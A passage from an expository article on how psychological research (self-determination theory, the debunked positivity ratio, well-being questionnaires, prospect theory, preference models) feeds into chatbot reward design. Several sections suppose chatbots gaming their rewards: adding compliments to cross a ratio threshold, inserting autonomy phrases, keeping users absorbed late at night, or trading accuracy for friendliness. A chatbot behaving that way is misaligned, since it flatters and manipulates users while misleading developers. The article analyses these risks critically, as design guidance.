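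In the same data, people who already valued distancing for their own reasons, which the theory calls autonomous motivation, intended to do much more of it. After adjusting for other motives, autonomous motivation had a correlation of 0.43 with intentions for the next week and 0.47 with intentions for the next six months. The choice of article had a correlation of only about 0.01 with either. A designer who saw only the correlations for motivation would expect far too much from changing the wording of a message.

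This doesn't refute the theory, because two minutes of reading hardly changed people's autonomous motivation. Reading the supportive article instead of the controlling one had a correlation of 0.034 with autonomous motivation. Even if autonomous motivation directly caused people's intentions, the article's effect on intentions should have been only about $0.034 \times 0.43 \approx 0.015$, which is within the result's margin of error.

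Legate and colleagues suggest that most participants had already read hundreds of messages about distancing, and that many already intended to do nearly as much as they could. They separately analyzed 1,981 people who took part within a month of the first restrictions in their countries. Compared with the controlling article, the supportive one reduced defiance about three times as much in this group as in the full sample, but it still did not change intentions. They had not planned this analysis as a test of their hypotheses, so the result needs confirming.

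Anderson and colleagues recommend that chatbots give reasons and let users overrule them, and the experiment modestly supports this advice. Users may find such a chatbot slightly less irritating than a bossy one. But if a developer rewarded a chatbot for phrases such as "it's up to you", it could score highly on autonomy without making anyone feel more in control of their life. The experiment did not measure well-being or test competence or relatedness.

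Substantial help may do more for autonomy than wording does. In the German cash trial, recipients reported greater autonomy and well-being. The theory predicts this, though the trial can't show that one caused the other. The money may have improved both directly, or people who felt better may have felt more in control. For now, developers can reasonably ask users about the three needs, since the answers may show how a system affects them. But there is not yet enough evidence to treat a higher score after one conversation as a sign that someone's life will go better.

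### The positivity ratio

In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when they have at least 2.9013 positive emotions for every negative one, and that flourishing breaks down above a ratio of 11.6346. They applied the same numbers to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013, other scholars had cited their article 322 times, and the paperback edition of Fredrickson's popular book advertised "the 3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life".

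An engineer might well copy such a number into a reward function, because it is exact and appears to come from a mathematical model. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, showed that the model had nothing to do with emotions. It consists of three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified description of convection, the circulation of a heated fluid:

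$$\frac{dX}{dt} = \sigma(Y - X), \qquad \frac{dY}{dt} = rX - Y - XZ, \qquad \frac{dZ}{dt} = XY - bZ$$

$X$, $Y$ and $Z$ describe the fluid's motion and temperature, $r$ measures how strongly it tends to circulate, and $\sigma$ and $b$ are constants. Lorenz used $\sigma = 10$ and $b = 8/3$. With these values, steady circulation becomes unstable when $r$ passes 24.7368, and the motion becomes chaotic.

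Losada had observed 60 business teams of eight people in meetings, while coders classified what they said as positive or negative, among other things. He counted the strong statistical links between members' behaviour and got averages of 32 for the most successful teams, 22 for the middling ones and 18 for the least successful. He then declared that this count was the $r$ in Lorenz's equations. In a later paper, he and a co-author connected $r$ to the ratio of positive to negative remarks, $P/N$, with a formula that used 16, the starting value of a computer simulation. Fredrickson and Losada put the threshold for chaos into this formula:

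$$\frac{P}{N} = \frac{r - 16 - 1}{b} = \frac{24.7368 - 17}{8/3} = 2.9013$$

Brown and colleagues found errors at every step. Losada gave no reason to think that emotions in a meeting follow Lorenz's equations, and published no measurements that would let anyone check. The 16 should not be in the formula, because it is the simulation's starting value, which does not determine the threshold for chaos. A starting value of 10 would have given a critical ratio of 5.15.

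There was also no psychological reason for $\sigma = 10$. Lorenz had taken it from another scientist, Barry Saltzman, who chose it in 1962 because it was convenient. Brown and colleagues point out that if Saltzman had chosen 16, the critical ratio would have been 4.17. The upper limit of 11.6346 was also mistaken, because chaos in the equations does not end at the corresponding value of $r$.

Fredrickson and Losada also studied two groups of students. In the first, the ratio averaged 3.2 among students they classified as flourishing and 2.3 among the rest. They took this as support because 2.9 lies between the two averages, but so do many other numbers. The flourishing group had only 36 students, and Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, calculated from the published statistics that these students' ratios had a standard deviation of about 1.8. The average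 of 3.2 was therefore uncertain by about 0.6 in either direction, so the data could not have supported a threshold accurate to four decimal places. Brown and colleagues also estimate that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9.

Fredrickson and Losada formally withdrew the model and its predictions. In her reply, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios* (2013), Fredrickson did not defend the mathematics but maintained that, within limits, people with higher ratios do better, which her critics agree is plausible. She also cited research on bipolar disorder, among other things, to argue that too much positive emotion can be harmful, and she called for further tests of whether a tipping point exists.

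Brown and colleagues found no evidence of a tipping point, and only weak evidence that the benefits of a higher ratio level off. In one study they reviewed, mental health was still better at the highest average ratio, which was 26.7 among older adults. They also doubt that one curve could describe everyone, since a cheerful outlook that helps American students might be dangerous for people in a civil war.

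Even without a threshold, a ratio is awkward to use in a reward. Someone who reports nine positive emotions and one negative emotion has a ratio of 9. Without the negative emotion, the ratio would be infinite. Brown and colleagues recommend using the share of emotions that are positive instead, which in this example would rise from 0.9 to 1. When they used this share, most of the apparent levelling-off disappeared, so it had come largely from the arithmetic of ratios.

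A threshold makes the problem worse because a single sentence can determine the whole reward. Suppose a developer gives a chatbot a bonus whenever its replies contain more than 2.9013 positive sentences for each negative one. Replies with eight positive and three negative sentences have a ratio of 2.67 and earn no bonus. One more compliment raises the ratio to 3.0 and earns the full bonus, whether or not the user has any reason to be pleased.

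## Turning a construct into a number

A finding that replicates can still mislead a designer if the number in the objective measures something different from what the study measured. Suppose a developer relies on the gratitude megastudy, in which short writing exercises improved people's self-reported positive feelings. The developer can't ask every user how they feel, so the reward counts grateful phrases in users' messages instead. A chatbot could raise that count by thanking users so often that they thank it back, without making anyone feel better.

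### Three questionnaires

Researchers usually measure well-being by asking people about it, but the common questionnaires ask about different things.

| Questionnaire | Subject | Sample item | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with Life Scale | Life as a whole | "The conditions of my life are excellent" | Five items, each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), for a total between 5 and 35 |
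| Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS) | Mood over a set period, such as the past week | How strongly the person felt "proud" or "nervous" | Ten positive and ten negative words, each rated from 1 to 5, for two separate totals |
| PERMA Profiler | Positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment | "How often do you become absorbed in what you are doing?" | Three items for each part, rated from 0 to 10 and averaged |

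*When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), which reports a trial of a nutrition app, treats the two PANAS totals as independent, since a person can feel a lot of pleasure and a lot of worry in the same week. A developer who subtracts one total from the other to get a single reward has created a new measure, and studies of the original totals may not apply to it.

The PERMA Profiler has eight more questions, on negative emotions, health, loneliness and overall well-being, and researchers don't always calculate its overall score in the same way. *Psychometric properties of the PERMA Profiler for measuring wellbeing in Australian adults* uses the 15 core items. *The Importance of Well-Being on Resiliency of Filipino Adults* describes an average that also includes the health questions, so someone with a bad back but an otherwise happy life would score lower on that version. The sample item on engagement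 also needs care, because a chatbot that kept people absorbed late into the night might raise their scores on it.

### Reliability, validity and comparability

Reliability is consistency. A bathroom scale that shows a different weight each time someone steps on it is unreliable, while one that always shows three kilos too many is reliable but wrong. For questionnaires, researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. If all the items vary by similar amounts, alpha depends only on the number of items $k$ and their average correlation $\bar{r}$:

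$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{r}}$$

With an average correlation of 0.4 between items, a three-item questionnaire has an alpha of 0.67 and a fifteen-item one has 0.91. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related.

In 1985, Ed Diener and his colleagues reported an alpha of 0.87 for their new Satisfaction with Life Scale and a correlation of 0.82 between people's scores two months apart. In the original PANAS study, from 1988, alphas were between 0.84 and 0.90. People's ratings of their mood on one day correlated at less than 0.5 with their ratings eight weeks later, but this isn't a flaw in the scale, because moods change.

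For the PERMA Profiler, alphas ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 across eight studies with 31,966 people. In the Australian study, alpha was 0.93 for the overall score but only 0.66 for engagement, whereas *COVID-19 Stress and Teachers Well-Being* reports 0.96 for engagement among teachers. A developer therefore can't assume that a published alpha will hold for a chatbot's users.

Unreliable measures also make effects look smaller. The expected observed effect is the true $d$ multiplied by the square root of the measure's reliability. If alpha is a fair guide to reliability, a true effect of 0.2 would appear as 0.19 on the overall PERMA score but 0.16 on engagement, and a study of engagement would need about 40% more participants to detect it than a study of the overall score.

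Showing construct validity, meaning that a score reflects what it is supposed to measure, takes more evidence. Researchers check whether a scale correlates more strongly with other measures of the same construct than with measures of different ones. *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context* reports that the scale's scores correlate strongly with other measures of flourishing and happiness, and negatively and generally more weakly with anxiety and depression.

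There is less evidence that the profiler measures five separate things. In the Australian data, a five-factor statistical model did not produce a usable solution, and a one-factor model fitted poorly. In the French study, the five scores were so closely related that engagement added little once the others were in the analysis. A designer who weights each part separately may therefore have less control than the formula suggests, because changing the weights on scores that move together hardly changes which system scores highest.

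Comparability means that equally satisfied people from different groups give the same answers. *Life satisfaction around the world* tested this for the Satisfaction with Life Scale with 56,968 people in 65 nations and 40 languages. The five items measured a single construct everywhere, and each was about equally closely related to it. A harder condition is that people with the same underlying satisfaction give the same answer to each item. The scale met this condition fully across genders and age groups, and partially across all the languages and all but three of the national groups.

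Joshanloo (2022), in *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences*, found full comparability between groups in a sample of 5,369 Dutch people and concluded that differences in the groups' scores reflect real differences in satisfaction. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the test can detect when one of the five items behaves differently from the others, but if everyone in one group avoids the top of the scale on all five, it may not distinguish their modesty from lower satisfaction.

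### Weather and life satisfaction

A more basic worry is that people make up their answers on the spot. In 1983 the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported a study in which interviewers telephoned fewer than 100 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days, but not if the interviewer had first asked about the weather. Schwarz and Clore argued that people judge their lives by their current mood, unless something reminds them that the mood has another cause. If the effect were large, a chatbot could raise its users' life satisfaction scores by cheering them up just before the questionnaire.

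Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless (2013), in *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, tested the claim with survey answers from more than a million Americans, collected over five years in all 50 states. Most weather conditions had no relation to life satisfaction, and the few significant effects were tiny. Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, ran nine experiments on mood, each with 118 to 401 people. In most of them, mood had no significant effect on life satisfaction or happiness, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in earlier research.

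In this case, the failed replication gives designers one less reason to distrust the measure. It doesn't rule out a small effect of mood, because even an experiment with 401 people in two roughly equal groups would miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. The American survey also used a single question about satisfaction, so it did not test the five-item scale directly.

Question order is a better-documented problem. Angus Deaton reported in 2012 that Americans rated their lives lower when Gallup's interviewers had just asked them about politics. The drop was much larger than the one during the worst of the financial crisis. A developer should therefore keep the questions that precede a well-being questionnaire the same for everyone, and should not have the chatbot ask for ratings at the end of a pleasant conversation.

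### Can happiness scores be averaged?

Most objectives add or average scores across users, which assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as the step from 9 to 10. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue that this assumption is unjustified because happiness answers give only an order, like first, second and third place in a race, and not the distances between them.

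Suppose three users of chatbot A all rate their happiness at 6, and three users of chatbot B give 4, 5 and 10. B has the higher average, 6.3 to 6. But if each step above 6 is worth only half a point, the 10 becomes an 8, B's average falls to 5.7, and A has the higher average. Bond and Lang examined nine well-known results from happiness research and found that none held without assumptions about how much happiness each step on the scale represents.

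Defenders of the scales reply that some ways of stretching them are much more plausible than others. Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald's *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings* (2022) used surveys that followed tens of thousands of people in Britain, Germany and Australia over four decades. People's ratings of their jobs, partners and homes predicted whether they would later leave them, and the relationship was close to a straight line. A straight line would be surprising if a 9 and a 10 were nearly the same feeling but a 4 and a 5 were far apart. Others suggest comparing medians, which keep their order however the scale is stretched. In the example, A's median is 6 and B's is 5 on either scale.

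Bond and Lang are right that we can't prove from the numbers alone that the steps are equal, but Kaiser and Oswald's result makes it hard to believe that they are very unequal. A developer can check whether the better of two systems still scores higher when the steps at the top of the scale count half as much. Assigning users to the systems at random also helps, because each system then gets a similar mix of people who rate generously and people who rate sparingly. Random assignment fails if the chatbot changes how people use the scale, for example by teaching them to describe an ordinary week as wonderful.

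### One need, several rewards

Designers can disagree about what a construct means even before they choose a questionnaire. Self-determination theory holds that people need to feel competent, and its texts treat this as a single need. Lintunen, Ady and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence*, start from an earlier analysis of texts published between 1985 and 2023, which found four distinct meanings:

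- effectance: seeing that one's actions have effects, even unintended ones
- skill use: seeing a chance to use a skill, or noticing that one is using it
- task performance: seeing that one is doing well at a task that takes skill
- capacity growth: seeing one's skills become stronger or more varied

They match each meaning to formulas that AI researchers use to make artificial agents explore and learn without outside rewards. For effectance, one such formula pays an agent for changing what it observes, and pays less for situations it has already seen many times. Formulas for the last two meanings include, in simplified form:

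$$R_{\text{task}} = -\,\text{distance}(\text{current state}, \text{goal}), \qquad R_{\text{growth}} = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here $C$ is the agent's recent success rate. The formulas describe an agent's own motivation, but a developer could apply the same ideas to a student and reward a tutoring chatbot accordingly. In an invented example, a student can solve 40% of a set of algebra problems alone. The task reward is the share of today's problems the student gets right, and the growth reward is the change after a week in what the student can do alone.

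| What the tutor does | Correct today, with the tutor | Correct alone a week later | Task reward | Growth reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives easier problems | 98% | 40% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Shows most of the steps | 95% | 42% | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Asks guiding questions | 60% | 55% | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The two rewards rank the tutor's behaviours in opposite orders. A stricter definition of task performance, which requires the task to take skill, would exclude the easier problems but still favour showing the steps over asking questions. A study showing that people who feel competent are happier can't settle which reward to use unless its questionnaire separates the four meanings. All four also concern what people observe about themselves, so a student who wrongly believes she has improved might report as much competence as one who has.

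A formula that suits one purpose can do harm when copied for another. CURIOUS, one of the systems that Lintunen and colleagues discuss, chooses what to practise by how fast its success rate is changing in either direction, so that it returns to skills it is forgetting. A tutor rewarded by the same formula would get the same reward whether a student's success rate fell from 40% to 25% or rose from 40% to 55%.

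### Asking a language model instead

Questionnaires are slow and many users ignore them. A language model can instead read the conversation and estimate the answers, but Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements* that without proper validation such scores are only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts.

*CARE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared such ratings with clients' own, using 793 text-based counselling sessions with 82 clients in China. After each session, the client rated the working relationship with the counsellor, including whether they agreed on goals and trusted each other. The best general-purpose models' ratings correlated with the clients' ratings at 0.40 to 0.49, depending on the question. The counsellors had just spent 50 minutes with the client, but their ratings correlated with the client's at only 0.22 to 0.30.

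A model that Li and colleagues trained for the task reached correlations of 0.46 to 0.52 with clients' ratings. These figures are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best version of the model using the same sessions they used to report its performance. A correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in ratings unexplained. The model also relied too much on what people said. One client arrived late and left early, but the model inferred high respect from the client's polite language. A chatbot's developer could similarly misread a user who says thank you and never returns.

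A measure of empathy that agrees with experts is no substitute for asking people whether they felt supported. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The typical kappa between a language model and the experts was 0.60, about the same as between the experts themselves. In one set of conversations, the people who had shared their problems also rated how understood or cared for they felt. Experts' agreement with them was only 0.11, compared with 0.33 for untrained raters. Kumar and colleagues caution that the untrained raters may have agreed more with the people seeking support simply because both groups rated generously. Still,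 a model that reproduces expert judgements may not have learned what makes people feel supported.

Language models don't always agree with human raters either. *StoryMI* (2026) generated therapy-style dialogues and found that model and human ratings correlated at 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but close to zero for empathy. This gives some support for using an automatic scorer to reward depth, but a designer who wants to reward empathy would need to validate the scorer on their own task.

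Estimating well-being itself is even harder. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and Luz (2026), in *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs*, gave 12 models transcripts of 111 people in Scotland talking for a minute or two about a typical day in lockdown. The models estimated each person's score on a questionnaire about autonomy, purpose and other aspects of well-being. The highest statistically significant correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.44.

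The paper's abstract gives a correlation of up to 0.8 on 80% of the data, but Loweimi and colleagues got this figure by sorting people by the size of the model's error and leaving out those with the largest errors. Leaving out the largest errors would improve almost any set of predictions. If the scores follow a bell curve, random guesses with the right average and spread would reach a correlation of about 0.45 once someone discarded the worst quarter of them. A developer can't discard the worst errors in practice, because finding them requires the questionnaire answers that the model is supposed to replace.

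Errors may also be larger for some groups than for others. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models predict people's life satisfaction from survey information about their income, health and other circumstances. The data covered 64,000 people in 64 countries. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. They gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom, and most gave too much to education. They also missed most of the differences between countries that people's circumstances didn't explain, and their errors were largest for the least satisfied people. These were mostly small models from 2024. Newer ones may do better, but they still can't recover information that is missing from a transcript.

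Having a model repeat a judgement shows only how consistent it is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran ImpactBench's automated judge three times on 240 conversations, and it gave the same verdict each time for 82.5% of them. Human experts also disagreed about some of the behaviours, most of all about whether a chatbot had guided a learner's own reasoning.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend treating the chatbot as an intervention, as in a medical trial, and collecting both people's conversations and their questionnaire answers. A developer could send a questionnaire to a random sample of users a few weeks later and compare their answers with the language model's scores. The sample would need to include enough dissatisfied users to show whether the model's scores fail to identify them.

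## Models of human choice used to infer what people value

A developer who distrusts well-being questionnaires can instead train a chatbot only on which replies people prefer. This training still depends on psychology, because a choice shows what someone values only if we assume something about how people choose.

### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards. Its formula is the one in the first section with $\beta = 1$. The general form, Boltzmann rationality, covers any number of options and lets $\beta$ vary:

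$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r_a}}{\sum_b e^{\beta r_b}}$$

Here $r_a$ is the reward of option $a$. In both versions, people make random mistakes, which become rarer as the stakes rise. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) lists Boltzmann rationality among the three standard assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers goals from behaviour. The simplest of the three is that people always choose the best option.

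Suppose 80 of 100 raters prefer a polite reply to a blunt one. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward model learns a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ points. If 80% also prefer the blunt reply to a rude one, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, and the model predicts that 94% will prefer the polite reply to the rude one, though real raters may not follow this pattern.

The 80% is also ambiguous. Perhaps everyone likes the polite reply somewhat better and raters sometimes choose the other by mistake, or perhaps 80 people always prefer the polite reply and 20 always prefer the blunt one. The formula treats the second case as if it were the first, so a chatbot trained on the scores would give those 20 people the reply they like less.

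A more serious error arises when raters judge some qualities more reliably than others. Suppose a friendlier tone and a more accurate answer are each worth one point to users, but raters notice tone easily ($\beta = 2$) and often miss factual errors ($\beta = 0.5$). If two replies differ in only one of these qualities, raters will choose the friendlier reply 88% of the time and the more accurate one 62% of the time. A reward model fitted with $\beta = 1$ throughout assigns 2 points to tone and 0.5 to accuracy, so the chatbot learns to sacrifice accuracy for friendliness.

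Some training methods don't use a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the chatbot directly from the comparisons, but its formula relies on the same assumption about choice, so it has the same weakness.

### Prospect theory as a training method

In prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people depart from rational choice in predictable ways. They judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as what they already have. They are less sensitive to changes farther from that point, so the difference between \$100 and \$200 feels larger than the difference between \$1,100 and \$1,200. They also give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion.

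In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a value function to people's choices between gambles:

$$v(\text{gain of } x) = x^{\alpha}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } x) = -\lambda\, x^{\alpha}$$

Here $x$ is the distance between the outcome and the reference point. For the median participant, the curvature $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the loss aversion $\lambda$ was 2.25. Winning \$100 is then worth about 58 units, and losing \$100 is worth about −129. This person would risk losing \$100 on a coin toss only if they could win about \$250 or more, ignoring the theory's claim that people misjudge probabilities.

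Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, turned this function into a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. DPO needs pairs of replies to the same prompt, whereas KTO needs only a label that marks a single reply as desirable or undesirable. Money gives way to $r$, the logarithm of how many times likelier the chatbot is to give the reply than it was before training. The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $r$ over the replies the chatbot now gives. Training tries to raise this value:

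$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a desirable reply} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for an undesirable reply} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, and $\beta$ now sets how quickly the curve flattens. With $\beta = 0.5$, $z_0 = 1$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, raising $r$ from 1 to 3 for a desirable reply lifts its value from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising $r$ to 5 and then to 7 adds only 0.15 and 0.07. The curve also flattens at the other end, so a "desirable" reply that the chatbot is extremely unlikely to give has little effect on KTO training. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but correct labels that are hard to learn may also have little effect.

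Only some of these features come from psychology. Single labels are a convenient data format whether or not prospect theory is true. The reference point and the curve come from the theory, though Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced its original power function with a logistic one because the power function made training unstable. The default settings omit loss aversion, the theory's best-known claim, by setting $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ both to 1. The recommended settings give desirable replies between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, whereas loss aversion would give undesirable replies more weight. For tasks such as preventing toxic replies, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that putting more weight on undesirable replies may work better.

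They also trained one small model with several versions of the method and scored it on school maths problems (GSM8K) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

| Version | Maths | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Curve that bends the same way for gains and losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line instead of a curve | 42.0 | 6.1 |
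| Undesirable replies count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable replies count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The reference point and the curve improved results on a test of maths and reasoning, while a setting close to human loss aversion made them worse. These results don't show that the curve describes how users feel, because a curve that flattens helps training ignore bad labels even if people experience gains and losses quite differently. In another experiment by the same researchers, a method that used rewards of only +1 and -1 did as well as DPO on all but the largest model, which also suggests that the mathematical shape of the training formula matters more than the psychology behind it.

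A developer could therefore keep using KTO even if prospect theory turned out to be false. *MR-Align* (2025), which adapts KTO to make reasoning models more factual, gives mainly practical reasons for using it. KTO works with single labels and handles unequal numbers of good and bad examples.

### How well prospect theory replicates

Prospect theory has held up much better than the typical finding in the SCORE project. In one of its best-known demonstrations, from 1979, most people preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so a consistent chooser would not switch when certainty is removed. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put questions like these to 4,098 people in 19 countries.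 The results replicated for 94% of the questions and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions, though the effects were usually smaller than in 1979.

That study tested patterns of choice and did not estimate $\lambda$. Researchers still disagree about how large loss aversion is. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this with two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 17 studies of financial gambles and found 1.31, and the other covered 33 studies of shoppers' brand choices and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. The three meta-analyses drew on different kinds of studies, so the narrow interval around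 1.96 understates how uncertain a designer should be about loss aversion in a new setting.

The average also hides large differences between people. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, offered real gambles to 3,000 people in three representative surveys of the United States. About half were loss tolerant, meaning they accepted gambles that included a possible loss and would lose money on average. Experts had predicted that 70 to 90% of people would be loss averse, as earlier studies, mostly of students, had found. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability, which helps explain why student samples were misleading. People's attitudes to gains and losses were fairly stable over time, and loss-tolerant people were more likely to have gambled recently, so the differences are not just noise.

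Loss aversion also differs in other groups. In *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion* (2026), 74% of the business owners and managers interviewed had a $\lambda$ above 1, and 30% had one above 3. Loss aversion was stronger among those with more market experience.

Because of these differences, the same change can have opposite effects on different people. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,524 people, of whom about three quarters were loss averse and one quarter gain-seeking. In one experiment, 500 people chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a line and a 50% chance of receiving a fixed payment instead, which was usually \$20 in one condition and usually nothing in the other.

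If people take what they expect to earn as their reference point, loss-averse people should work more when they expect the \$20, because a small payment would feel like a loss. Gain-seekers should work less. Across the two experiments, more loss-averse people responded more strongly to higher expectations. Gain-seekers responded in the opposite direction in one experiment, and in the same direction but less strongly in the other. An analysis that treated everyone as loss averse would have found little or no effect of expectations.

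A designer who measures each user's loss aversion instead of assuming an average may get different results depending on the method. *Heterogeneity in Loss Aversion Estimates across Modeling Approaches* compared four methods using data from 686 people. The methods agreed on the median of a group but gave significantly different estimates for individuals.

Suppose a user turns down \$150 to give up an evening with friends. If she feels losses twice as strongly as gains, her refusal shows only that the evening is worth more than \$75 to her after correcting for loss aversion. If she weighs losses and gains equally, it is worth more than \$150. A system that assumes $\lambda = 2$ for everyone could advise her to spend the evening on a shift that pays \$100, which would be bad advice if she isn't loss averse.

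### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Watching more of this user's choices could show whether she treats gains and losses differently. She does if she would pay only \$75 for an extra evening with friends but refuses \$150 to give one up. Her choices can't show whether this is a mistake to correct or part of what she cares about, since losing a regular evening with friends may be worse than never having had it. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, summarises a related objection by the researchers David Gal and Derek Rucker, that "loss aversion" labels a pattern of choices without explaining it.

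Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all of the person's biases. A learner sees only the actions. At least three absurd explanations fit any behaviour perfectly:

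- The person wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- The person wants exactly what they do and never makes a mistake.
- The person wants the opposite and always picks the worst option.

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation can't rule out absurd explanations of their behaviour. Nor does it help to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well. The absurd explanations are among the simplest available because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, while a realistic account of someone's values and biases is longer. Reversing both the values and the planner in the realistic account gives another that fits just as well and is almost as short. This part of the argument is less formal than the rest, since simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe the explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann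 have to assume a reasonable one.

Learning what people value may still be possible despite this result, but some assumptions must come from outside the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people often agree about when someone else is irrational. A psychological finding can establish that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, but whether an AI system should correct for this is a value judgement that no replication can settle. Horter and colleagues make such a judgement when they give less weight to choices that seem to reflect a cognitive bias.

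### When small errors stay small

Once a designer has chosen a human model, the next problem is how much its remaining errors matter. The worst case that Hong and colleagues found, in which a tiny error ruins the inferred values, is contrived. It needs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Under their milder assumptions, the limit on the damage is:

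$$\text{expected } \lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the person's true values, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, and $D$ for the average gap between real and predicted behaviour in the situations the person encounters. Because the error in the inferred values is squared, $D$ must fall to a quarter of its size to halve the guaranteed limit on that error. The constant $c$ measures how sharply behaviour changes with values, and if it is close to zero, the guarantee is almost useless.

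The formula holds if the data single out one best set of values and behaviour responds consistently to changes in values. Roughly, this means that if making chocolate more valuable to someone lowers their chance of choosing vanilla, making chocolate even more valuable never raises that chance. Hong and colleagues found that this second condition can fail even in a simple navigation task.

The guarantee is also weaker for decisions about the distant future, so it is least useful to a designer who wants to infer people's long-term goals. Suppose the model gets someone's discount factor (how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later) slightly wrong. The formula's limit on $D$ is then proportional to the error, with a multiplier that grows with the person's patience. The multiplier is about 100 times larger for discount factors near 0.99 than for factors near 0.9.

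Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The volunteers misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learning algorithm designed to assume near-perfect play gave inaccurate estimates of where they were trying to land, but the estimates improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into its model.

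This is encouraging for designers who can make their models more accurate. However, each change in the experiment moved the model straight towards the truth, and adding a bias that doesn't exist moves it away. In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, a person's irrationality did far less damage when the learner knew its type than when the learner treated the person as Boltzmann-rational.

Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that the inferred values are guaranteed to be close to the true ones only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with nearly the same values. One common error, getting $\beta$ wrong by the same factor for every choice, always passes this test because it scales all the inferred values equally and preserves their order. This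 doesn't apply to the reward model that overvalued tone, because $\beta$ differed between tone and accuracy there. Scaling also matters when a developer adds the learned reward to other terms, since it changes their relative weight.

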